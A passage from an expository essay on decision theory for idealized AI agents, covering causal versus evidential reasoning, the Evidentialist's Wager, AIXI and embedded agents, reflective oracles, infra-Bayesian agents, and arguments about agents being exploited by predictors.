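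Causal and evidential builders can disagree even without a predictor. Suppose two laboratories with similar staff and methods are each deciding this month whether their machine will cooperate with the other's in a single prisoner's dilemma. Neither machine can inspect the other. A causal builder treats the other laboratory's decision as independent and builds a defector. With the same payoffs as before, an evidential builder builds a cooperator if she thinks the other laboratory is more than 75% likely to make the same choice, just as she would cooperate with an imperfect twin. Most predictors of a particular AI will probably make their predictions by studying that AI, and in those cases the two theories agree. They disagree about whether existing resemblances between the people and institutions building AIs should affect what they build.

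### More like values or more like beliefs?

People who think about advanced AI disagree about what follows from these different end points. Some think a decision theory is more like a set of values than an empirical belief. Intelligent agents with different values don't come to want the same things by thinking harder, and on this view nothing makes them converge on a decision theory either. The main evidence is that agents starting from CDT and from EDT would rewrite themselves into different agents.

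Others find this hard to believe, at least about simple cases, because they expect a more intelligent agent to learn to cooperate with exact copies of itself. A causal agent would rewrite itself to do so, but only with copies whose behaviour the rewrite can affect, and not with a twin too far away for it to influence.

Those who expect more convergence accept this limit but deny that it makes decision theories like values, because beliefs don't always converge either. Suppose two people wonder whether a coin is fair or lands heads 75% of the time. One starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it is biased, and the other with odds of 1 to 9. Each head multiplies both their odds by 1.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5. After 75 heads and 25 tails, the first person's odds are over 4 million to 1 and the second's are about 53,000 to 1, so both are nearly certain that the coin is biased. But someone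 who began by giving the biased coin a probability of zero will never believe in it, however many heads she sees. Rational believers thus converge within classes, depending on which possibilities they ruled out at the start. Decision theories may likewise form a few classes, and perhaps nearly all the minds that anyone will build belong to one of them. Supporters of this view also point out that values are less fixed than the comparison suggests, since a mind usually has only a partial grasp of what it wants and has to work out the rest by reasoning.

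The comparison with priors is a good one, but the people with the coin converge because each toss is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. No such evidence separates CDT from EDT in Newcomb's problem. Followers of both theories expect one-boxers to go home richer, so watching a thousand people play would surprise neither. A decision theory therefore seems more like the prior itself, which an agent cannot choose on the basis of evidence. If so, intelligence alone would not give an agent the theory its designers wanted.

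If so, designers might try to make an AI cautious about decision theory, as some hope to make it cautious about values. It would avoid acts that depend on a theory people might reject after more thought, and it would help them think it through. Others would rather have the AI do the philosophy itself. The agents discussed so far have all used their present theory to judge the alternatives. An agent could instead ask which theory is correct, and be persuaded by an argument even when changing would bring no benefit by the standards of its present theory. But nobody knows how to specify good philosophical reasoning well enough to be sure that a machine is doing it, and an AI that reasoned badly about decision theory could make a mistake and then preserve it.

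### An agent that is unsure which theory is right

An agent open to argument would probably not be certain of any decision theory. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that such an agent should act as EDT recommends, even if it thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be right, provided that it is altruistic and that enough other agents' decisions correlate with its own.

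In a moral version of Newcomb's problem, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor expected the agent to take only B, and none if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time. By evidential reasoning, taking only B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8. By causal reasoning, taking both saves exactly one more life. If the agent gives evidential decision theory a probability of *c* and causal decision theory the rest, and weights each theory's stakes by its probability, it should take only B when 8.8*c* > 1 − *c*, that is, when *c* is above about 10%.

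MacAskill and colleagues then point out that the universe is probably very big, so many similar individuals may face similar choices. If the agent takes one box, that is evidence that they will too, and that they will save more lives. Under CDT the agent has no influence on any of them, so its stakes don't change. Let *N* be the number of agents who make the same choice, including the agent itself, and suppose for simplicity that they match it perfectly. The condition for taking one box becomes

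$$c>\frac{1}{1+8.8N}$$

With a thousand such agents, a probability of a little over 0.01% for EDT is enough. The agent has to be altruistic because the extra stakes are lives saved elsewhere, which someone who wanted only the doses in front of her would have no reason to count. MacAskill and colleagues add that the argument works equally well for FDT, which is also sensitive to non-causal correlations.

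The calculation assumes that an agent unsure of its decision theory should hedge, rather than follow whichever theory is in fact correct. MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging with a variant in which the first box certainly holds $980,000 and the second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor, which is 99% accurate, expected one-boxing. By evidential reasoning, taking both boxes and taking only the second are each worth exactly $990,000, while by causal reasoning taking both is better by $980,000. An agent that is 90% confident in EDT therefore has nothing to lose by taking both boxes, and it seems clear that it should. If the first box is empty instead, CDT is indifferent and EDT favours taking only the second box by $980,000, so even an agent that is 90% confident in CDT should leave the empty box.

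MacAskill and colleagues also appeal to how intuitions change with the stakes. Suppose taking the second box gains only a stick of gum, while the prediction determines whether the first contains a million doses of a life-saving cure. Taking one box then seems right. If the predictor is nearly infallible, the stakes can be reversed so that taking one box gains only some gum according to EDT, while taking both saves a million lives according to CDT. Taking both then seems right. Yet EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two in both cases. In an experiment they ran with other researchers, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT. This is evidence that people hedge, but weaker evidence that an ideal agent would.

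Their best example is a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves to everyone's satisfaction which decision theory is correct. Lives depend on the choice of boxes, so it would seem reckless not to read it. Yet if EDT is correct, buying the book and then taking one box is $5 worse than just taking one box, and if CDT is correct, the same is true of taking both. So neither theory alone can recommend buying the book, and only an agent that takes into account its own uncertainty about which theory is correct has a reason to buy it.

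Hedging between decision theories could also help an agent that can rewrite itself. In retro blackmail, rewriting itself saves the agent $100 million by EDT's reckoning, because the rewrite is evidence that the researcher never releases the virus. By CDT's reckoning, it costs at most $50 million. An agent that weights the two theories by their probabilities will make the change if it gives EDT a probability above one in three. But an agent that is unsure only between EDT and CDT still takes both transparent boxes once it has seen the million, since that is the better choice under either theory. It would leave the thousand only if it also gave some probability to a theory like UDT.

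The argument for hedging works only if the size of a gain under EDT can be compared with the size of a gain under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a way to make the comparison. Counting a life as worth the same under both theories is natural, but it isn't the only option. If the agent instead rescaled each theory so that the gap between its best and worst options was always 1, the number of distant agents would make no difference. The agent would then follow whichever theory it thought more probable, and the Wager would fail.

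The result also depends on what the correlated agents want. Some might reason exactly as this agent does but have opposite goals. If it takes one box, that is evidence that they too will get more of what they want, which it regards as a loss. Let *G* be the expected number of other agents who share its goals and *B* the expected number who oppose them, and suppose that each faces equal stakes. Then EDT's stakes are 8.8 × (1 + *G* − *B*), and if *G* equals *B* the agent is back at the 10% threshold. This can happen even though the true numbers are unlikely to balance exactly, because the agent can act only on its expectations. Still, the agent knows that at least one agent, itself, combines its way of reasoning with its goals, and evolution or shared origins may produce more agents like it than agents opposed to it. These are reasons to expect *G* to be larger than *B*, but they don't show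 by how much.

MacAskill and colleagues note that several leading cosmological theories imply an infinite universe. In that case, the total number of lives saved may be infinite whatever the agent does, so the agent needs some other way to compare outcomes. Even in a finite universe, a large enough *N* would let a tiny probability of EDT outweigh near-certainty in CDT, which many people will find as suspicious as Pascal's argument for belief in God. The stated version of the Wager avoids the most extreme cases by requiring that the agent's probabilities for the two theories not differ greatly.

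An ideal agent could follow this argument only if it already had probabilities for the competing theories and a rule for combining their recommendations. Neither comes from its ordinary beliefs about the world or from its goals. An agent that started out certain of CDT would give EDT no weight, no matter how many other agents resembled it, and would consider the $5 for the book wasted.

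## Giving AIXI a decision theory (from 2015)

Most of the agents in these arguments are only sketches, with some beliefs, some goals and a puzzle to solve. A complete mathematical definition of an ideal agent might leave fewer questions open. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published one in 2000 and named the agent AIXI. His definition covers what AIXI believes before it has seen anything, how it learns and how it chooses. Theorists often use AIXI as a model of perfect intelligence. Because the definition specifies what AIXI does in every situation that AIXI can represent, it seems to include a decision theory already.

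### An agent outside its world

AIXI and its environment take turns. On turn *t*, AIXI sends an act *a*ₜ and receives a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. Let *h* be the history of acts and percepts so far. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the act. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages over them. In the notation of Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, its prediction is

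$$\xi(e_t\mid h,a_t)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e_t\mid h,a_t),\qquad w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

The sum includes every environment that a computer program could generate, with or without random numbers. *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment, so one that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. This builds in a preference for simple explanations. After each percept, AIXI adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule:

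$$w(\nu\mid h\,a_t e_t)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e_t\mid h,a_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid h,a_t)}$$

It then follows the policy π that promises the most reward:

$$\pi_{\text{AIXI}}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k\;\Big|\;h\Big]$$

The expectation is over the futures that result when π chooses the acts and ξ supplies the percepts. The discount factor γ < 1 makes later rewards count less, and multiplying by (1 − γ) keeps the total between 0 and 1. No real computer could run AIXI, because it has to weigh infinitely many environments and plan for an endless future.

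These formulas never assign a probability to AIXI's own acts, which always appear to the right of the conditioning bar, as inputs from outside the environment. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controls and is affected by it only through the screen.

Because of this, AIXI never has to choose between EDT and CDT. Suppose it gives equal weight to an environment where Newcomb's opaque box is full and one where it is empty. Considering an act leaves both weights at one half, because only percepts change them. To treat the act as evidence, AIXI would need the probability that an agent in each environment takes one box, which it doesn't have. Conditioning on the act and intervening on it therefore give the same result.

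AIXI could still learn to take one box. Because it sees the contents only after it acts, another possible environment follows the rule "the million appears if the agent takes one box". If AIXI played many rounds and tried both acts, it would give this rule more weight and start taking one box. It can't represent whether its act produced the money or merely matched a prediction. Meulemans and colleagues similarly observe that an AIXI-like agent can always imitate an evidential agent if it is given a single environment in which every correlation looks like an effect.

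An agent that is outside its world also can't learn that the world might interfere with it. Wyeth describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions but never predicts them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

### The choice returns inside the world

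In a paper that first appeared in 2015, Everitt and colleagues put the agent inside its environment. The agent's model, μ, now assigns probabilities to the agent's acts as well as to its percepts, and a hidden state of the world can influence both. An act can therefore be evidence about the hidden state, and someone has to decide whether the agent should use that evidence.

When the agent acts more than once, there is a further question. It could treat only its next act as evidence, or everything it is going to do for the rest of its life. For an agent with a policy π and a lifetime of *m* turns, Everitt and colleagues define three values:

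$$\text{Action-evidential: }V^{\pi}(h a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h a_t)\big(u(e_t)+V^{\pi}(h a_t e_t)\big)$$

$$\text{Policy-evidential: }V^{\pi}(h a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h a_t,\pi_{t+1:m})\big(u(e_t)+V^{\pi}(h a_t e_t)\big)$$

$$\text{Causal: }V^{\pi}(h a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h,do(a_t))\big(u(e_t)+V^{\pi}(h a_t e_t)\big)$$

In every definition, the part in large brackets is the utility of the next percept plus the value of the rest of the agent's life. The definitions differ only in the probability they assign to the next percept. In the policy-evidential version, π with the subscript *t*+1:*m* stands for everything the agent would do after this turn.

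CDT does not split in the same way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same probabilities for the next percept as intervening on the next act alone. This is because later acts can't cause earlier percepts, and intervening on later acts gives no evidence about earlier percepts.

One of their examples separates the two evidential versions. Half of all agents carry a parasite that will make them sick, at a cost of 10, and that also makes them fond of cats. An agent can first see a doctor, who cures any infection for a fee worth 4. If it stays away, it may meet a kitten. Healthy agents always meet one, and infected agents do so 20% of the time. An infected agent pets the kitten with probability 80% and a healthy one with probability 20%, and petting is worth 1. Both evidential agents would leave a kitten alone, because petting it would be bad news,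 while the causal agent would pet it. Their first choice is whether to see the doctor:

| | See the doctor | Skip the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | −4 | −4.4 |
| Action-evidential | −4 | −4.3 |
| Policy-evidential | −4 | −3.5 |

For the action-evidential agent, skipping the doctor is no evidence of whether it is infected. It has a 40% chance of meeting no kitten, which happens only to infected agents, and this contributes −4. If it does meet a kitten, leaving it alone will lower the chance of infection to 1 in 21, which contributes about another −0.3. The total is worse than the doctor's fee, so the agent pays the fee. The policy-evidential agent also considers, before it has met any kitten, that it would leave one alone. It takes this as a sign of health, lowers its estimated chance of infection from 50% to about 35%, and stays at home.

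This result depends on how conditioning on a policy is defined. Everitt and colleagues keep only the histories in which the agent's acts agree with the policy. In their calculation, an agent that meets no kitten still makes a second, meaningless choice, which agrees with the policy half the time. Without that choice, every history with no kitten would agree automatically. The chance of infection would then be 51%, skipping the doctor would be worth −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would pay the fee like the others. One could instead treat "would leave a kitten alone" as a trait that 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones have. The chance of infection would then be 20%, and skipping would be worth −2. So treating its policy as evidence does not determine what an agent should do unless conditioning on a policy is also defined.

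In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Neither evidential agent wants to look, because each knows that it would take both boxes after seeing inside. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, each expects $990,000 from taking only the opaque box without looking. The action-evidential agent expects $501,000 from looking, because the act of looking is not evidence about the contents. The policy-evidential agent already counts its later two-boxing as evidence, so it expects only $11,000 from looking. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking, and the action-evidential agent up to $489,000.

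The policy-evidential agent also assigns $990,000 to the plan of looking and then taking one box whatever it sees. It can't adopt this plan, because Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent would still want to follow at every later step. An updateless agent would follow the plan, so conditioning on one's policy is different from being updateless.

Everitt and colleagues think decision theories should be judged by which agent wins, meaning which gets the most utility. They do not derive any of the three theories from the definition of the agent, and they find that none of the three is the final answer. CDT loses in Newcomb's problem, and both forms of EDT lose by refusing to pet the kitten. But they apply the test differently in the two cases. On average, agents that pet kittens end up worse off, because more of them are infected. Petting wins only when the agents compared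 have the same infection status, and Lewis used this kind of comparison to defend taking both boxes.

They also observe that CDT needs more information than EDT. One can rewrite any model to have a single hidden state by treating the rest of the uncertainty as chance in the percepts. This doesn't change the probability of any sequence of acts and percepts, or either evidential agent's choices. It can change the causal agent's choices, which now match the action-evidential agent's. So an agent that has only learned which percepts tend to follow which acts knows enough to apply EDT, but to apply CDT it must also know which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues call the general principle for deciding this an open question. EDT is therefore easier to define for a learning agent, but this practical advantage is not evidence that EDT is the correct theory.

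### Reflective oracles

An agent inside its world may share that world with equally capable agents, but AIXI can't represent such a world. It considers only environments that a program could generate, and no program can run AIXI, so it leaves out any environment that contains a second AIXI. AIXI's usual guarantee of learning to predict well then doesn't apply, because the guarantee requires AIXI to give the true environment some weight from the start. Game theorists call this requirement a *grain of truth*.

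Adding the missing policy does not help. Suppose two agents plan by predicting each other. If we add the second agent's policy to the possibilities the first considers, the first agent's predictions change, and its best policy may change too. The second agent has not considered this new policy, and adding it to the second agent's possibilities changes that agent's policy. Meulemans and colleagues describe the solution as a fixed point, a set of possibilities large enough to include the agents that reason with it.

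In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano constructed a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A *reflective* oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it. Given a program *M* and a number *p*, it reports whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*.

This seems to allow a paradox. Suppose *M* asks the oracle whether *M* is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Whichever answer the oracle always gave would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by choosing at random when the true probability is exactly *p*, which here is 1/2. If it answers yes half the time, *M* outputs 1 half the time, so either answer is acceptable. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that some oracle can meet this standard for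 all programs at once. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that game theory resolves similar paradoxes by letting players randomize.

Later work added such an oracle to AIXI. The resulting agent considers environments that contain other agents of its own kind, so each can assign nonzero probability to the others' actual policies, a condition called a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this to agents that don't know the rules of the game they are playing, and proves that some of them converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own policy.

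Reflective oracles don't lead an agent to cooperate with its twin in a single prisoner's dilemma, because the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Each agent can learn from the oracle how likely the other is to cooperate, but an agent that treats the other's policy as part of a fixed environment still gains by defecting, even if it knows that the other is an exact copy. Agents' ability to predict each other therefore doesn't settle whether they should treat their own acts as evidence.

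### Trusting one's future self

Wyeth gives an agent a reflective oracle and also lets it treat its acts as evidence. The agent has a single probability distribution ξ over the whole sequence of acts and percepts. It chooses the act with the highest expected reward, given the history and the act:

$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h a\Big]$$

Here γᵢ is the weight the agent gives to rewards on turn *i*. Although the formula counts all future rewards, the agent chooses only its next act. It *predicts* its later acts the same way it predicts everything else. The cleaning robot could therefore learn that it misbehaves in certain rooms and stay out of them.

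The disadvantage is that the agent may doubt itself when it has no reason to. Wyeth illustrates this with a swimmer on an island who wants to reach a better one. She could easily swim there, but once she is in the water she could also choose to sink. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim, but an agent that only predicts its later acts may stay on the island because it isn't sure it would swim.

Wyeth offered a theorem about when this agent would do as well as AIXI. Let ψ be the true environment, assumed to be deterministic, and let π be the agent's actual policy. Suppose the agent's distribution gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that ψ is the environment and π is its own policy. According to the theorem, if δ is small enough, the agent does almost as well as the best possible planner in ψ. An agent that makes the best choice at each step, and expects to keep doing so, wouldn't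 need to plan further ahead.

Wyeth later added a note that the theorem is "currently broken" and that he doesn't think it is true as stated. The proof goes wrong where it assigns values to acts the agent doesn't take, because those values can be too low. In the island example, suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. The agent is 99% confident that it follows its actual policy, which is to stay, and to swim if it ever found itself in the water. When it considers jumping, it has to condition on jumping, which rules out the hypothesis that it follows this policy. All its confidence moves to the hypotheses that made up the remaining 1%, and if agents who jump also sink under those hypotheses, jumping is worth 0. So the agent stays and gets 0.5, when it could have had 1. Raising its confidence to 99.99% would make no difference.

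To get the result Wyeth wanted, the agent would have to trust itself even after doing something it was sure it wouldn't do. If it expected to swim once it was in the water, however it got there, its one-step choices would agree with AIXI's plan. But this stronger assumption already includes much of what planning was supposed to provide. The agent also can't learn this trust from experience, since it never does the things it is sure it won't do. Wyeth thinks a different oracle, one that favours cooperation, might repair the theorem.

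Even a repaired theorem would not show that an ideal agent has to follow EDT. The theorem concerns an agent that is nearly certain of its environment, which responds only to the agent's acts. No hidden state connects the act with anything else, so EDT and CDT recommend the same acts. Wyeth presents agreement with AIXI as a basic test of whether a theory for embedded agents makes sense, and a causal theory could also pass it. He chose the evidential rule at the start because it lets the agent learn from its own acts.

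### Play against copies

Meulemans and colleagues develop the same idea for groups of agents. They use *universe* to mean a complete description of an agent and everything around it. Their embedded agent averages over universes, much as AIXI averages over environments, but it updates the weights after its own actions as well as its percepts. If it cooperates, it gives more weight to universes in which agents like it cooperate.

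Meulemans and colleagues derive one part of this from the preference for simple explanations. If describing one agent takes 100 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 200, while describing two copies of the same agent takes little more than 100. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore favours universes in which agents resemble each other. The researchers prove that under such a prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about the rest of its universe, so an ideal agent with this prior should expect others to be somewhat like itself.

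But a causal agent could have exactly the same prior. Meulemans and colleagues derive their agent's expectation of similarity, but its use of its own act as evidence is a design choice. They describe two ways to get predictions from the prior, conditioning on the next act or intervening on it. They choose conditioning because it allows forms of cooperation that a causal agent can't reach, and because it matches today's AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for causal interventions. They leave out FDT and the policy-evidential theory because these are hard to formalize in their setting and have little connection with current models. These are sensible reasons for a designer, but a causal decision theorist would not count cooperation with a twin in favour of conditioning.

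Their example of repeated prisoner's dilemmas shows that the prior also matters a lot. As in Soares and Fallenstein's example of the copied agent, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The two agents are exact copies but don't know it. Each remembers the earlier rounds but cares only about the current one. Each agent gives a prior probability *c* to the other being its copy, and 1 − *c* to the other having a policy drawn independently from the same pool.

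If the other player is a copy, cooperating is better by 1, and if it is independent, defecting is better by 1. The agent therefore cooperates once it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy. Until then both agents defect, and each round in which they match is evidence that they are copies. Let *m*ₖ be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would defect for *k* rounds against a defector. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

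$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)\,m_k}$$

Suppose *m*ₖ is 0.6 after one round and 0.4 after two, and gradually falls to 0.2, because a fifth of the pool would defect forever. An agent that starts with *c* = 0.3 is 42% confident after one round and 52% after two. From the third round on, it and its copy cooperate. If *c* is 0.1 instead, its confidence never rises above 36%, and the two copies defect forever.

Each permanent defector predicts the other's defection perfectly, so experience gives it no mistake to correct. Either could learn more by cooperating once and seeing what the other does, but given its beliefs this never looks worthwhile. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity supports a large *c*, which would make cooperation the normal result among copies. A causal agent would defect in every round even if *c* were 1.

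They prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best by its own evidential reasoning, and its predictions about what actually happens are almost correct. Permanent defection and eventual cooperation both qualify. If an agent's prior treats its own policy as independent of everything else, the result is the usual Nash equilibrium.

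Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter equilibrium, in which all the agents agree about how the others would act if one of them departed from its policy. The agents can't learn this by watching each other, since no such departure happens, so Meulemans and colleagues have nature or a designer supply it, for example through genetic kinship or a rule that an AI will play against itself. Wyeth's swimmer has the same problem, because an evidential agent needs probabilities for what follows from acts it is certain not to perform.

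### Infra-Bayesian agents

All these agents average over possible worlds with a single prior. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, gives this up. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, when it has no basis for doing so. It then picks the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{(\lambda,\mu,b)\in\Psi(\pi)}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]+b\big)$$

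Ψ(π) is the set of hypotheses, μ is a probability distribution over histories, and *f* is the total reward from a history. The numbers λ and *b* keep the agent consistent over time. When an observation rules out some histories, the reward that the agent expected from them is added to *b*, so the observation alone need not change its ranking of policies. An updateless agent likewise still counts what its policy earns in worlds that it now knows are not actual.

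Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working infra-Bayesian agent. In one experiment, it repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine could also cost the agent 1,000. The agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead planned for the worst case.

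When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knew everything. A standard Bayesian agent that began with the correct 99% probability of a risky world did equally well, but one that began with 1% had a median regret of about 610. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The designer of an ideal agent therefore has to decide how the agent should deal with ignorance as well as how it should treat its own acts.

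In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent picks a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)*p* + (1 − α). The policy's expected reward is

$$10\big[(2\alpha-1)p+(1-\alpha)\big]+(1-p)$$

which increases with *p* when α is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, for instance, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. Aryal and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 episodes and found that their agent consistently chose the best policy, one box above 55% accuracy and both boxes below it.

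An EDT agent would switch at the same point, since Lewis's formula also gives 0.55 for these prizes. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an evidential agent takes one box too, but argue that theirs does so for the correct reason, because it represents how the prediction depends on the policy. However, they supplied that dependence themselves by giving the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule connecting its policy with the prediction, and they note that it had nothing to learn. With the problem fully specified, preparing for the worst case made no difference either. An agent that used the same worst-case rule but modelled the opaque box's contents as independent of its policy would plan for an empty box and take both boxes.

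## Whether losses to other agents force a change of theory (from 2017)

The definition of an ideal agent may not specify its decision theory, but losses to other agents could still force agents to abandon some theories. If a theory leads its followers to accept bad deals, anyone who can predict them has a reason to offer such deals. The followers then lose resources until they change their theory or until rivals with a better one take over. By this argument, all very capable agents will have a decision theory that nobody can exploit.

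In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines a better-known version of the argument, which concludes that advanced AIs will behave as if they maximize expected utility. The argument is that an agent that doesn't will accept a series of trades certain to leave it worse off, and that making AIs competent should remove such weaknesses. Bales sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT as largely a separate issue. But agents that follow either theory maximize expected utility and can still lose money to someone who predicts them.

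### Two boxes for a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted he would take box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would take neither. Box 1 holds money unless she predicted box 1, so the probability that it does is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For box 2 it is *p*₀ + *p*₁. Together these come to

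$$(p_0+p_2)+(p_0+p_1)=1+p_0\ge 1$$

so at least one box has a probability of one half or more. By causal reasoning, buying that box is worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and the buyer takes it. But the box he takes holds money only if the seller was wrong, so on average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Once he has paid, he takes his own purchase into account and agrees that the box is worth only $0.75. An evidential agent makes this calculation before buying and declines.

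The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least $0.05 but loses about $0.055 on average.

When told that one-boxers end up richer, causal decision theorists usually reply that two-boxers never had the chance to get the million. The buyer here can't say this, because he could have walked away with the money he came with. The difference matters because a predictor can make anyone miss out on a prize. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) shows how to construct a problem case for any theory. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) describes a predictor that puts the best prize in a box that an observer thinks the agent is unlikely to choose. With ten boxes, the observer must think the agent is at least 90% likely to choose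 the wrong one, whatever theory it follows. Neither result shows that an agent will pay to play when it could leave for free.

Deliberating until his beliefs settle, as some causal decision theorists recommend for the psychopath button, does not help the buyer either. If he ends up thinking he is equally likely to take either box, he expects to gain $0.50 from either one, so he still buys one. He still loses if the seller can predict how he breaks the tie.

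So far the loss is only an average, and the two sides disagree about how an agent should calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit in advance to refusing the boxes, and he knows that he will buy one on Tuesday if he gets the chance. On Monday he thinks about that purchase as an outside observer would and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He would have kept all his money by refusing on both days.

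CDT's recommendation also changes once Newcomb's predictor has scanned the agent, who can then no longer influence the boxes, and EDT's changes once the agent sees into transparent boxes. The buyer's change of mind is much harder to defend, because between Monday and Tuesday he neither learns anything about the boxes nor loses any influence over them.

### What a causal agent can do about it

The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict. He would then pick a full box at least half the time and gain at least $0.50 on average. But CDT doesn't require him to toss it, because when he is indifferent between the boxes, tossing looks no better than taking one. *Dicing with death* discusses a case of Ahmed's in which the man in Damascus can pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin choose his city. The coin would cut his risk of dying from near certainty to one half. Yet under CDT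 he seemingly shouldn't pay, because if he is undecided, he already thinks he has an even chance of surviving in either city.

A seller who can see the buyer toss the coin can also deny him any benefit by emptying both boxes whenever he tosses it. Tossing then *causes* a loss, so a causal agent goes back to choosing without the coin. Some agents have no unpredictable coin to toss. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. People are somewhat predictable too: Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

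If the buyer can't randomize, he can't follow a rule that requires a ratifiable choice, because none of his options is ratifiable. If he is sure that he will take one box, the other looks better, and if he is sure that he will take neither, both look full.

On Tuesday, he could instead follow the policy he would have chosen on Monday. Buying nothing is a better policy than paying to cancel, so he avoids the certain loss. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so on Monday a policy of buying a box still looks better than either of these, and he still loses $0.25 on average. It is also hard to say how far back he should go to choose his policy. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If it follows the policy it would have chosen by CDT just before its first decision, it takes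 one box. Without the decision about the peppermint, its first decision would come after the scan, and it would take both boxes.

The most promising repair is to represent the buyer's ignorance with several sets of probabilities instead of one, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If he judges each option by its worst case across these sets, as the infra-Bayesian agents do, he buys nothing. He still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, since that is $1,000 better on every set. But he also turns down some good bets. If a stranger who knew nothing about him had hidden $3 in one of the two boxes, and the buyer had no coin to toss, he would refuse to pay $1 for either.

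Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and it seems to be one for an agent that others can predict. But the pessimistic buyer avoids the loss and remains a two-boxer, so the case is not a general argument for taking one box.

### Selling good news to an evidential agent

Evidential agents decline the boxes, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that others can systematically exploit them too. Their example, called XOR blackmail after the logical operation "exclusive or", works like the scandal message to the share-trading AI. An honest predictor finds out whether a homeowner has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has termites or will pay, but not both, and the letter explains this rule.

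An evidential agent pays for the same reason the AI did, although paying has no effect on the termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, someone who would pay loses $990 more on average than one who would refuse.

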